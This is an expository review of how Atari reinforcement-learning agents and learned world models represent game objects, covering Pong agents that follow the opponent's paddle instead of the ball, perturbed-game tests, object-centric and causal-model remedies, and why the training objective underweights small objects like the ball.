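An agent could play by using the height of the opponent's paddle in place of the ball's. The two heights have a correlation of 0.996, so a linear prediction of the ball's height from the paddle's has an R² of 0.996² ≈ 0.992. If the ball's height is spread roughly evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and the prediction is typically off by 45 × √(1 − 0.992) ≈ 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centred it on the predicted height would usually hit the ball. The ball also flickers on the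 screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue. The correlation breaks down when the opponent misses, but the ball is then moving away from the agent, so the agent doesn't need to return it.

The researchers trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong, where they scored 16.4 on average. Professional games testers score 14.6 and random play scores −20.7. The researchers then made the opponent invisible. It went on playing exactly as before, and the ball was still in plain view, but the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. On the usual scale,

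human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

they went from 105 to roughly 0. DQN agents dropped in much the same way, and so did agents that received a list of objects in place of the picture.

Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, had not revealed this. For both PPO and DQN, they highlighted the ball and the two paddles, which suggests an agent that follows the ball and aims past its opponent. All three objects may well have affected the output, but the maps could not show what the agent used each one for. Delfosse and colleagues compare the case to the game CoinRun, where agents learn to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin that was placed there during training.

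An agent that follows the opponent has less need to record the ball's exact height, which could explain a small part of why probes recovered so little from a winning Pong agent. But the probes also looked for the opponent's paddle, and they still did poorly. The hidden-opponent test also only measures what an agent uses, so the network could still encode the ball as well.

### Easier games, lower scores

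In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Pong is a special case. They built HackAtari, software that alters Atari games by editing the console's memory during play, and tested agents on 17 games and 32 altered versions. The agents had trained only on the original games, using one of six algorithms (DQN, its descendants C51, i-DQN and MDQN, PPO, and IMPALA).

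For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original version for 15 minutes and then played one altered version for another 15.

The table gives a selection of average scores, first in the original game and then in the altered one.

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
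| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: enemies and falling coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Boxing: player's figure coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
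| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| StarGunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

In Freeway, the player helps a chicken across a busy road. When all the cars were parked, the DQN agent typically failed to get the chicken across even once. Across the 15 games that people also played, changing the game made IMPALA lose more than half its score in ten, and the other algorithms did worse, while people improved in 13.

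Blüml and colleagues measure each change relative to random play:

change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The formula gives a change of about −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people. The increase for people amounts to only three points, and they lost badly in both versions. They scored −12 against the motionless opponent, not far from PPO's −15.

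The human comparison is also weaker than the paper's title suggests for other reasons. Only eight or nine people played each game, and their results varied widely. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. People could also keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' networks were frozen. Even so, an agent's failure to cross an empty road is hard to excuse when it can cross a busy one.

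A drop in score doesn't always mean that the agent followed the wrong object. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Without monkeys, such an agent scores nothing. It had learned to do what earned points, and removing the monkeys makes the game easier only for a player who wants to reach the baby. In two other games, the changes may not have made the game easier. People also did worse in Ms. Pacman with a new maze, and slightly worse in Bank Heist with police cars in constant pursuit.

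Some agents maintained or even improved their scores. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031. IMPALA's small drop in Pong is within measurement uncertainty, so training on reward alone doesn't always produce an agent that depends on the opponent's movements. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating its policy may help. IMPALA also used a more complex network, and nobody has tested these explanations separately.

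### Following the wrong object, or thrown by a strange picture?

The objection that an agent may fail simply because the situation is unfamiliar applies to every one of these altered games.

Colour changes are a useful control because they alter the picture but not how the game works. The results support the objection, at least for agents that see pixels. Colouring the player's figure red in Boxing cut PPO's score from 99 to −1. An agent that fragile could fail almost any altered game, so its failure in one of them is poor evidence of a shortcut involving another object. Relying on an object's colour is arguably a shortcut too, but a different one. Some colour changes do no damage, however, and PPO scored 413 in Breakout with all the bricks coloured red, slightly more than its usual 391.

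Another control is to hide something irrelevant. The nearest case in HackAtari is StarGunner without its mountains, assuming these are only scenery. IMPALA played as well as before and DQN kept 86% of its score, but i-DQN fell from 55,411 to 9,726. So removing scenery may be enough to spoil some agents' play. In Pong, the equivalent would be to hide the score digits and see whether the agent still returns the ball.

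These results make the invisible opponent a less convincing test. The motionless opponent is a better one because every object is still on the screen in its usual colours and only the combination of positions is new. Against it, five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA coped with this change even though it collapsed when the colours in Boxing changed, so an agent can evidently be sensitive to appearance and still handle the altered Pong.

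It would help to know where the agents moved their paddles, because scores alone don't distinguish an agent that follows the opponent from one that is merely confused. An agent that follows the opponent should stop level with the opponent's motionless paddle, while a confused agent could end up anywhere.

### Handing the agent the right objects

If agents pick the wrong cue from the pixels, one remedy is to give them the designers' objects as input instead. Delfosse and colleagues had already used the OCAtari software to show that PPO agents can learn from the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. On eight unaltered games, these agents did at least as well as agents trained on pixels.

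The remedy can fail completely on altered games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong. Some agents got a list of objects and their properties, some got images with everything except the objects blacked out, and the rest got ordinary images. The blacked-out images came in four versions that kept different amounts of detail about each object. All the agents reached a perfect score of 21 in the original game.

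| Input | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | −4.4 | not reported |
| Masked images (four versions) | 8.3 to 20.0 | 21.0 |
| List of objects | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agents with the most explicit information about the ball did worst. They lost every point when the opponent stood still, even though they received the ball's position in the usual format. These agents never saw a picture, which largely answers the objection about strange pictures. The altered game wasn't simply too hard either, because the masked-image agents, which had also trained only on ordinary Pong, won every point against an invisible opponent.

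The HackAtari tests contain a similar case with a colour control. Blüml and colleagues report that agents with object lists scored 87 in Boxing whether or not the player's figure was red, as one would expect. With the cars stopped in Freeway, the same kind of agent's score fell from 31 to 0, which unfamiliar colours can't explain. The agents may have relied on the cars' regular movement, but the scores don't show exactly what went wrong.

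To see why correct objects don't guarantee correct use, compare two rules for Pong:

- Move up if the ball is above my paddle.
- Move up if the opponent's paddle is above my paddle.

In training, the ball and the opponent's paddle are usually within a few pixels of each other, so a rule based on the ball's height and one based on the height of the opponent's paddle nearly always produce the same action and earn the same reward. Training on reward therefore provides almost no basis for learning the ball rule instead of the paddle rule. An object list spares the agent from having to find the objects, but it doesn't fix this problem, because it supplies both heights, correctly labelled and equally easy to use.

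The masking paper suggests that masked images worked better because of convolutional networks, which process neighbouring parts of an image together. The ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle, so such a network may relate those two more easily. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agents given ordinary images also used convolutional networks and still lost to the motionless opponent. Masking also didn't help consistently when other games changed their rules or movements.

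### Removing the misleading variable

A more direct remedy is to let a person see which variables the agent uses and delete the wrong ones. Delfosse and colleagues designed SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) for this purpose. SCoBots have two concept bottlenecks, which are stages where all the information must take the form of quantities that people can understand.

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, with each one's type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied this list from the game's memory.
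2. A set of functions written by people computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these relations.
4. After training, another algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

A person can trace the tree's decision in any frame. In one frame of Skiing, the agent steered right because the distance to the left flag was greater than 15 pixels. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The Pong rule is the most direct evidence of the shortcut, since the researchers could read it rather than infer it from a score. But this evidence applies to the SCoBot, and for agents that see pixels, the shortcut is still inferred from their behavior.

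The researchers corrected this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again, so that no later stage could use it. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the old one, and could also play against an invisible opponent. It won with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching, so winning never required knowing the opponent's position. A person can also remove a single property, such as colour, or stop a function from comparing a particular pair of objects.

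Delfosse and colleagues also tried leaving the opponent in the list and adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Those agents did not learn to rely on the opponent either. The extra reward favors the first of the two rules above.

Both corrections need a person who knows what the agent should be using. Knowing this is easy in Pong and probably much harder in a game with dozens of objects, or in one where the misleading object also matters for good play.

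Even a reward based on the right objects can have unintended results. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, but the game gives the large reward for this only at the end. When researchers added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, the agent learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. With both rewards, the agent scored −6,530, compared with about −23,000 without guidance and −4,336 for a human player.

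In the HackAtari tests, SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. In Freeway, their score rose from 30 to 41 when the cars were stopped. Some of this robustness came with weaker play in the ordinary game, as in Boxing, where they scored 51 and PPO scored 99. Most changes to how a game works still caused large drops for object-based agents in general.

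The experiments also gave SCoBots nearly perfect object lists. When the researchers removed 5% of objects from these lists and added position errors of about three pixels, the versions that kept the neural network learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. Mazes are also difficult, because a list of small moving objects doesn't describe the walls.

### Learning what causes what

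Reading a decision tree reveals the shortcut only after the agent has learned it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Delfosse et al., 2025) proposes giving agents a causal model of which variables in the game affect which others. An agent that knew the opponent moves because the ball does could infer that the ball would keep its course when the opponent stopped.

Their method, COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), extracts such a model from recorded play. It first finds the objects in each frame and then uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to link their properties to bytes in the game's memory. In Pong, it finds that the ball's height on the screen is byte 54 minus 14. It then looks for a formula that predicts how that byte changes:

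byte 54 ← byte 54 + byte 56

Byte 56 is new, so COMET adds it to the list of variables to explain and repeats the search until it finds no new variables. A language model (GPT-4o) then gives the variables readable names and correctly identifies byte 56 as the ball's vertical speed.

Dillies and colleagues tried this on Pong and Freeway, using about 8,000 steps of human play for each. COMET found the right bytes for all the objects' properties, and the right rules for the ball's movement. But for the height of the opponent's paddle, which is in byte 21, it found this rule:

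byte 21 ← byte 21 + byte 56

The opponent moves up or down depending on whether the ball is above or below its paddle, but this formula gives it the ball's vertical speed. The two rules agree on the vast majority of frames, and the search selected the simpler one. This mistake is closely related to the one COMET was meant to prevent, in which agents confuse things that move together.

The mistake may be fairly harmless to an agent that only has to return the ball, because the ball still moves independently of the opponent in the model. It would matter more to an agent planning a shot that the opponent can't reach. In Freeway, a similar error made the cars' modeled movement depend on a byte that was constant during play. When the researchers changed that byte by hand, the cars' speed stayed the same.

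That check suggests the solution Dillies and colleagues propose for Pong, which is to change the ball's speed and see whether the opponent's rule still holds. However good the list of objects is, recorded play can't distinguish between two rules that fit it equally well, but a single well-chosen intervention might. COMET doesn't yet make such interventions automatically. It also needs access to the game's memory, which an agent that sees only the screen doesn't have. The researchers have not yet trained an agent on the models COMET extracts.

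## Do learned simulators of a game keep track of its objects?

Training a world model to predict the next frame encourages it to keep track of the ball, because the ball is part of the frame. Model-free agents lack this training signal. Probes find the ball in world models, quite precisely in Pong. But when researchers run the models without real frames to correct them, the ball may vanish or turn round in mid-air, and new policies trained inside the models lose badly at the real game.

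### Training inside a learned simulator

Most of these agents repeat three steps. The agent plays the real game and stores the frames, actions and rewards. The world model then trains on the stored play. The policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates, which researchers call learning "in imagination". The main advantage is that the agent needs little real play. The usual Atari test limits agents to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours per game.

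*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, one of the best-known agents of this kind. An encoder turns each frame into a set of discrete codes, and a recurrent network carries information forward from earlier codes and actions. Together these make up the latent state. From it, the model predicts the reward and whether the game continues, and a decoder redraws the frame. Another part predicts the next codes before the next frame arrives. Training minimises

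L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred penalises errors in the redrawn frame, the reward and the end-of-game signal. L_dyn penalises the difference between the predicted codes and the encoder's codes for the real frame. L_rep uses the same difference to push the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. The policy takes the latent state directly as input and is trained on predicted sequences of 16 steps.

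Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built IRIS, which predicts the 16 symbols of the next frame one at a time. A decoder turns the symbols back into a picture, and the policy learns from these pictures. DIAMOND, the work of Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, skips the symbols. During training, the network D receives a noisy copy x̃ of the true next frame x, along with earlier frames and actions, and has to remove the noise:

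L = E‖D(x̃, past frames, past actions) − x‖²

DIAMOND's world model generates each new frame in three of these noise-removing steps. The policy is a separate network that takes only images as input, so the agent doesn't use the world model when it plays the real game. Finding the ball in the world model is therefore not direct evidence about the policy.

All three models have to reproduce the whole screen, unlike MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model but never has to redraw the picture. Every object therefore has some effect on training, but a small object has very little. These models usually work with images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which the ball in Pong covers about one pixel out of 4,096. If the image error is an average over all pixels, leaving out the ball raises the error no more than getting any other single pixel equally wrong.

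Small visual errors can matter a lot to an agent. Alonso and colleagues compared sequences generated by IRIS and DIAMOND, and noticed that in Asterix, IRIS turned an enemy into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again within four frames. Only a few pixels change, but the agent is supposed to avoid enemies and collect rewards. DIAMOND's sequences did not have this fault, and its agent scored 3,699 in Asterix, compared with 854 for IRIS. The agents' other parts are similar, so Alonso and colleagues think the world model is probably responsible for the difference in scores.

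### Finding the ball in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames per game, using the Atari memory labels as the true values. The table shows R² for Breakout from whichever layer scored best.

| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
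| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The raw pixels already predict the other two columns well, so only the ball columns are informative. With an R² of 0.58, the typical error for the ball's height is still about 65% of the error from always guessing the average. For the horizontal position in IRIS, it is about 39%. So the probes recover the height only roughly, and a nonlinear probe hardly helps. In Pong, linear probes reached an R² of 0.95 or more for the ball in both models. Zhang suggests this is probably because the screen has no bricks and fewer objects.

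These scores are limited evidence about prediction. In IRIS, the encoder that turns a frame into symbols gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten transformer layers, which do the predicting, raise this only to 0.85. The encoder is trained only to redraw the current frame, so most of what the probe finds was there before any prediction. Zhang interprets this as a division of labour, in which the encoder represents where things are and the transformer represents how they change. That may well be right, but the probes tested only for positions in single frames, so they can't show whether the transformer represents the ball's speed or direction.

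Zhang's pushes along the probes' directions are only weak evidence that IRIS *uses* these positions, because Zhang did not compare them with pushes along random directions. The sizes of the effects raise another doubt. Zhang measures the change in the predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. A push of length 40 produced a change of only 0.002 along the ball's direction and 0.033 along the paddle's. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle.

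But equally long pushes needn't move the two objects equally far. A push of length α changes the probe's own reading by

α‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector, which differs from one probe to another. The same push might amount to 2 pixels of movement for the ball and 30 for the paddle (these numbers are invented). Until someone converts the pushes into pixels, the comparison doesn't show which object matters more to IRIS.

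### Five simulators that break the game

Probing a model on a real frame tests whether it represents the ball's position, while running it forward tests whether it also predicts the ball's later movement correctly. IRIS seemed to do well when run forward on Pong. After training on 120 games, it received two real frames and the actions from a recorded sequence, and it reproduced the ball, the paddles and the change of score. Micheli and colleagues call these predictions "pixel perfect", but they show only one sequence.

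In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave five other models harder tests. They trained DreamerV3, DIAMOND and three similar agents called TWISTER, Simulus and STORM, then froze the world models. They connected each model to a PPO policy trained on the real game. For 512 steps, the policy chose an action based on the generated frame, and the model generated the next frame.

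All five models made obvious mistakes. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3, and the agent's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND. The ball bounced incorrectly off the paddle in TWISTER and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus. In STORM, the paddle did not respond properly to the actions. Lu and colleagues judged the sequences by eye and note that the same kind of failure can occur in several models. However, the generated games looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions.

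They also trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual training method, and tested it on the real game. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. The last column shows results of the same test on all 26 games.

| World model | Original agent, Pong | New policy from frozen model, Pong | Games in which the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
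| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

The DreamerV3 agent was already losing, so it is a poor example of a strong agent with a weak model. Each score also comes from a single training run. But the other four agents lost 29 points or more, which is hard to put down to chance. (The researchers left DIAMOND out of the larger test because it needs about 17 days of computing per game.)

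The size of the drop varies a lot between games. With Simulus, the score fell from 8,220 to 0 in Kangaroo but only from 31.6 to 30.8 in Freeway. Policies trained in STORM's frozen model scored exactly 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play scores about 10,800. A policy that does so much worse than random has probably settled on a useless action, which fits STORM's trouble with responding to actions better than it fits a lost object. The scores show that the frozen models are poor for learning a game from scratch, but the scores alone don't show that every model lost track of something on the screen.

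### Right position, wrong movement

DIAMOND's world model can yield an R² of 0.98 for the ball in Pong and still simulate the game poorly. Zhang and Lu and colleagues studied separately trained models, but both results could be true of the same one. Suppose that a model represents the ball's position perfectly but gets its vertical speed wrong by 0.2 pixels per frame. Nobody would notice the error on the next frame, but after 50 frames the ball would be 10 pixels off. That is more than half the height of the 16-pixel paddle, so a paddle placed to meet the real ball would miss the simulated one. A probe on real frames would not detect this error, because each new frame shows the ball in its correct position.

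*Understanding the limits of latent world models* makes the distinction precise. It calls a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the game must always have different latent states, so that no information is lost. And predicting forward must give the same result as waiting for the real next frame and encoding it:

f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}

Here z_t is the latent state at time t, a_t is the action, and f̂ is the model's prediction. A probe tests only the condition about lost information. To test the other condition, the paper runs the model forward for H steps and calculates the R² between the predicted latent states and those obtained from the real frames. It calls this latent rollout consistency.

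The clearest demonstration uses CartPole, where a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it. The researchers gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions. Probes kept a perfect R² of 1 at every noise level, but the planner's reward and rollout consistency fell together as the noise increased.

Trained models show a milder version of the same problem. The paper tested DreamerV3 and two other world models on CartPole and two other simple control tasks. In most conditions, the error in reading off positions was 0% to 7% of the error with shuffled labels. For velocities it was 3% to 22%, and models trained on pictures did much worse than models that received the true state. Velocity is harder because it doesn't appear in any single picture. When one of the models, TD-MPC2, also received the true velocities in CartPole, its rollout consistency after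 ten steps rose from 30% to 81%.

The reward hardly changed, though, because TD-MPC2 was already solving the task with a policy and estimates of future reward that made up for its model's poor predictions. When the researchers removed these and planned with the frozen model alone, the versions trained on pictures did far worse in two of the three tasks. These tasks have no opponent and no ball to return, so the results don't prove that the Pong models fail for the same reason. Probing IRIS and DIAMOND for the ball's speed would help test this. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a related result in a simple navigation task, where one model did at least as well as another on every probe of the agent's position but was worse at planning. According to the paper, the cause may be the predictions or the planning method.

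Other errors come from gaps in the recorded play. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a simulated Pong ball that jumps back into play when someone scores, and finds that such impossible events are most common where training data is scarce. In a simulated game of football played by cars, *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a ball left alone tends to start moving, because players rarely leave it alone. DIAMOND, trained on 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike, lets the player jump again in mid-air. Real players seldom try this, so the recordings contain few examples of it failing. In each case the model has learned how the ball or the player usually moves, which isn't quite the game's rule.

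### How the agents play well anyway

Lu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't need a reliable simulator. The world model may serve mainly to generate extra training data close to the agent's current play, while real data keep correcting it. Suppose the model wrongly lets the ball bounce back when the paddle misses it. The policy might learn to ignore the ball, but it would then lose points in the real game, and training on those games would correct the model. If the model is frozen, it no longer gets these corrections, so the policy can keep exploiting the error.

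To test this idea, they froze the world models at 50%, 75% or 100% of the normal training time and let everything else continue, including real play. They ran every agent to 150%. Freezing lowered DreamerV3's final score from 1.0 to −19 or below, DIAMOND's from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2, and TWISTER's from 21.0 to between 7.4 and 19.2. But Simulus did better with a frozen model, scoring 18.2 to 20.5 instead of 14.8.

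If the updates matter, freezing earlier should do more harm. STORM's final scores fit this pattern, at −7.2, 11.6 and 20.0 for the three freezing points from earliest to latest, and 20.4 without freezing. DIAMOND's scores show the opposite pattern, with the lowest coming from the latest freezing point. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains part of the gap.

Comparing the two experiments gives some support to the "local" part of their idea. STORM's existing policy still scored 20.0 after further training with a model frozen at the end of normal training, whereas a new policy trained from scratch in a frozen STORM model scored −21.0. This gap would be expected if the model works mainly near its own agent's style of play. But the existing policy may simply have kept the skill it already had, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

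### Making the ball count for more

Since the ball was involved in so many of the failures, Lu and colleagues tried giving it more weight in training. They used SAM2, an image segmentation program, to mark the ball's pixels in the stored frames, and added a loss that they call Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization (CGSReg):

L_CGSReg = Σ m_p (x_p − x̂_p)² / max(1, Σ m_p)

The mask m_p is 1 for pixels that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere, x_p is the true pixel value, and x̂_p is the model's version. Dividing by the size of the mask makes the loss an average over the ball alone, however small the ball is, and the 1 in the denominator covers frames with no ball. The full training loss becomes

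L = L_image + λ L_CGSReg + L_other

If the ball is one pixel in a 64 by 64 image, even λ = 0.01 gives that pixel about 42 times the weight of any other.

The researchers trained each world model on a fixed set of 100,000 recorded steps, with and without the extra loss. They then used one learning method to train all the new policies on the pictures that the frozen models generated. The table shows average scores in real Pong, with the best of three values of λ in each case.

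| World model | DIAMOND's recorded games: without → with | STORM's recorded games: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 → −13.4 | −18.6 → −15.2 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 → −1.0 | −19.7 → −15.1 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 → −8.3 | −21.0 → −17.2 |
| Simulus | −16.8 → −5.1 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 → −21.0 | −21.0 → −21.0 |

Four of the five models improved, and in three of them the ball also moved more plausibly. The reported gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose λ using the same Pong scores they report, and the best of three noisy results tends to beat a single baseline. The improvements on DIAMOND's games are probably too large for this to explain, but those on STORM's games may not be. The wrong λ can also lower the score. With DIAMOND on its own recorded games, λ = 0.01 gave −1.0, but λ = 0.1 gave −18.7, about nine points worse than without the extra loss.

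Nearly all of these policies still lose to the computer opponent. The choice of recorded games sometimes mattered more than the extra loss. Switching from DIAMOND's games to STORM's raised Simulus's score by almost 18 points without a change to its training. The method also needs a person to specify which object matters. Lu and colleagues point out that this works for a ball, which occupies particular pixels, but not for a rule of the game.

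Training a world model on the objects its designers think matter has helped before. Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner created the Memory Maze for *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022). In it, an agent with a first-person view has to keep returning to coloured objects. They trained the world model from DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor, on recorded walks through mazes, and probed its latent state for the objects' positions. In mazes on a 9 by 9 grid, the best version had a mean squared error of 6.2, compared with 17.2 for a model without memory and 23.9 for always guessing the average. These errors correspond to an R² of about 0.74 with memory and 0.28 without. On a 15 by 15 grid with six objects, the same calculation gives about 0.48 and 0.13.

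The probe was a network with four hidden layers, because a linear probe could not extract the maze's layout. A probe that powerful might have worked out much of the layout itself, but on an untrained world model it predicted the walls only slightly better than a constant guess.

Pasukonis and colleagues then trained playing agents whose world models also had to predict where the objects were. This made little difference in the smallest mazes, because the agent was already close to the maximum. The number of objects reached per episode rose from 31.4 to 44.5 on the 11 by 11 grid, from 21.4 to 37.3 on the 13 by 13 grid, and from 5.6 to 14.7 on the 15 by 15 grid. So ordinary training had left out object information that the agents could have used.

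### One slot per object

Another approach designs the network to separate objects without naming them. The model's latent state is divided into several vectors, called slots, and each slot is encouraged to represent one object. *GOLeWM* (2026) does this for PushT, the block-pushing task. A linear probe on all the slots together predicted the positions of the pusher and the block with a correlation of 0.999, and the block's angle with 0.939. One slot alone predicted the pusher's position at 0.999, and a different slot predicted the block's position at 0.999 and its angle at 0.934. DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image network, did better on the angle, at 0.979.

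Slots that match the objects seem to help with planning. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) finds that planning success closely follows slot quality until the slots separate the objects well, and then levels off. But the usual measures of slot quality are less informative when the important objects are small, and the ball in Pong is very small.

An agent also needs a policy that can take advantage of the slots. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) built an agent, STICA, that averaged 11.9 on eight navigation tasks with many objects, versus 10.2 for DreamerV3. When they removed its parts one at a time on two of the tasks, the object-based world model with an ordinary policy was only slightly better than a similar model without slots. Most of the improvement came from policy and value networks that process each object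 separately and give less weight to objects that don't matter for the task.

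## What does the training objective force a network to keep?

In Pong, training on reward does not directly penalize a network for failing to record the ball's height. Training to redraw the screen does, but only weakly, because the ball is so small. Under either objective, a network will do worse in training if it loses information it needs, but it may keep or lose anything else. For a simple game, one can work out what information is needed without looking inside a network.

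### Enough for what?

Suppose a network turns what it has observed into a latent state z. This z can be enough for any of three jobs:

- *Acting*: z determines a good action.
- *Predicting value*: z determines how much reward will follow from each way of playing on.
- *Predicting observations*: z and the coming actions determine the next frames, as far as anything can.

To return the ball in Pong, the agent only needs to know whether the ball is above, below or level with its paddle. In the source code of JAXAtari, a re-implementation of Atari games, the paddle moves up to 12 pixels at a time, while the ball's height changes by at most 2 pixels per frame, so the paddle can just chase the ball.

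Now suppose that the ball is flying level towards the agent, 80 pixels above its paddle. "Up" is a good move whether the ball is 80 frames away or 4, so an agent that only has to act can give both situations the same latent state. But their values are very different. The paddle can easily reach the ball in 80 frames but not in 4, so in the second case the agent is about to lose a point.

Predicting value also requires the position of the opponent's paddle, which moves only 2 pixels per frame. If the ball will reach the left side in 10 frames and the paddle is 60 pixels from where the ball will arrive, the agent is about to win a point. An agent can play well without this information, as the SCoBot did after researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects.

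| What z must contain | To return the ball | To predict value | To predict the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball above, below or level with the paddle | yes | yes | yes |
| Ball's distance and speed | no | yes | yes |
| Opponent's paddle | no | yes | yes |
| Score digits | no | only near the end of a game | yes |
| Colours | no | no | yes |

The last column contains the whole designer ontology, so predicting the screen looks like the safest way to make a network learn it. The trouble, as with the learned simulators, is how little the ball counts. JAXAtari draws it 2 pixels wide and 4 pixels tall, on a screen of the same size as the one in the Farama Foundation's documentation. Its share of the screen is

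(2 × 4) / (160 × 210) = 8 / 33,600 ≈ 0.024%

The agent's paddle covers 64 pixels, and the walls at the top and bottom cover 4,160, or 520 times as many as the ball.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) reports that when part of an Atari agent was trained to reconstruct the screen, most screens ended up with the same latent state and the reconstructions left out the foreground completely. Probes do find the ball in IRIS and DIAMOND, but its small weight in the training objective probably still matters, since giving it more weight helped four of the five models that Lu and colleagues tested.

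The ball's small weight also helps explain why a model with lower prediction error isn't always better for choosing actions. According to *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), Lambert and colleagues showed in 2020 that the two are only loosely related, and that lower error can even go with worse control. In Pong, misplacing the ball adds almost nothing to the pixel error, but it can throw off the predicted reward by a whole point. This mismatch is the main argument for training a model on value instead.

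### Value equivalence

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues made the value standard precise and called it value equivalence. The value of a state s under a policy π is the reward that the agent can expect if it follows π from there:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the coming rewards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. As He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain, one version of the standard, called proper value equivalence, requires a model to give the correct value for every policy in some set Π. Another version looks only k steps ahead. It requires the model to get the sum

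r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ)

right on average, where sₖ is the state after k steps and v is any function from a chosen set that assigns numbers to states.

How much a model has to keep depends on which policies are in Π. For a policy that returns every ball, a situation with the ball 40 pixels above the paddle has the same value as its mirror image, with the ball 40 pixels below, so a model could treat the two as one. If Π also contains a policy that always moves up, the model has to distinguish them, because their values differ under that policy. If Π contains every deterministic policy, planning with the model is certain to find the best one, given enough computing.

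PPO agents only have to choose actions and estimate future reward under their current policy, which is a much weaker requirement. This may be part of why linear probes recovered so little from PPO agents that won at Atari games. Some networks trained on Othello games also seem to keep only as much of the board as predicting moves requires.

Proper value equivalence requires only that a model give the correct values for the policies in Π. Even if Π contains every policy, a model could meet this requirement without a separate variable for the ball, by using quantities that nobody has a name for.

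### What MuZero's model contains

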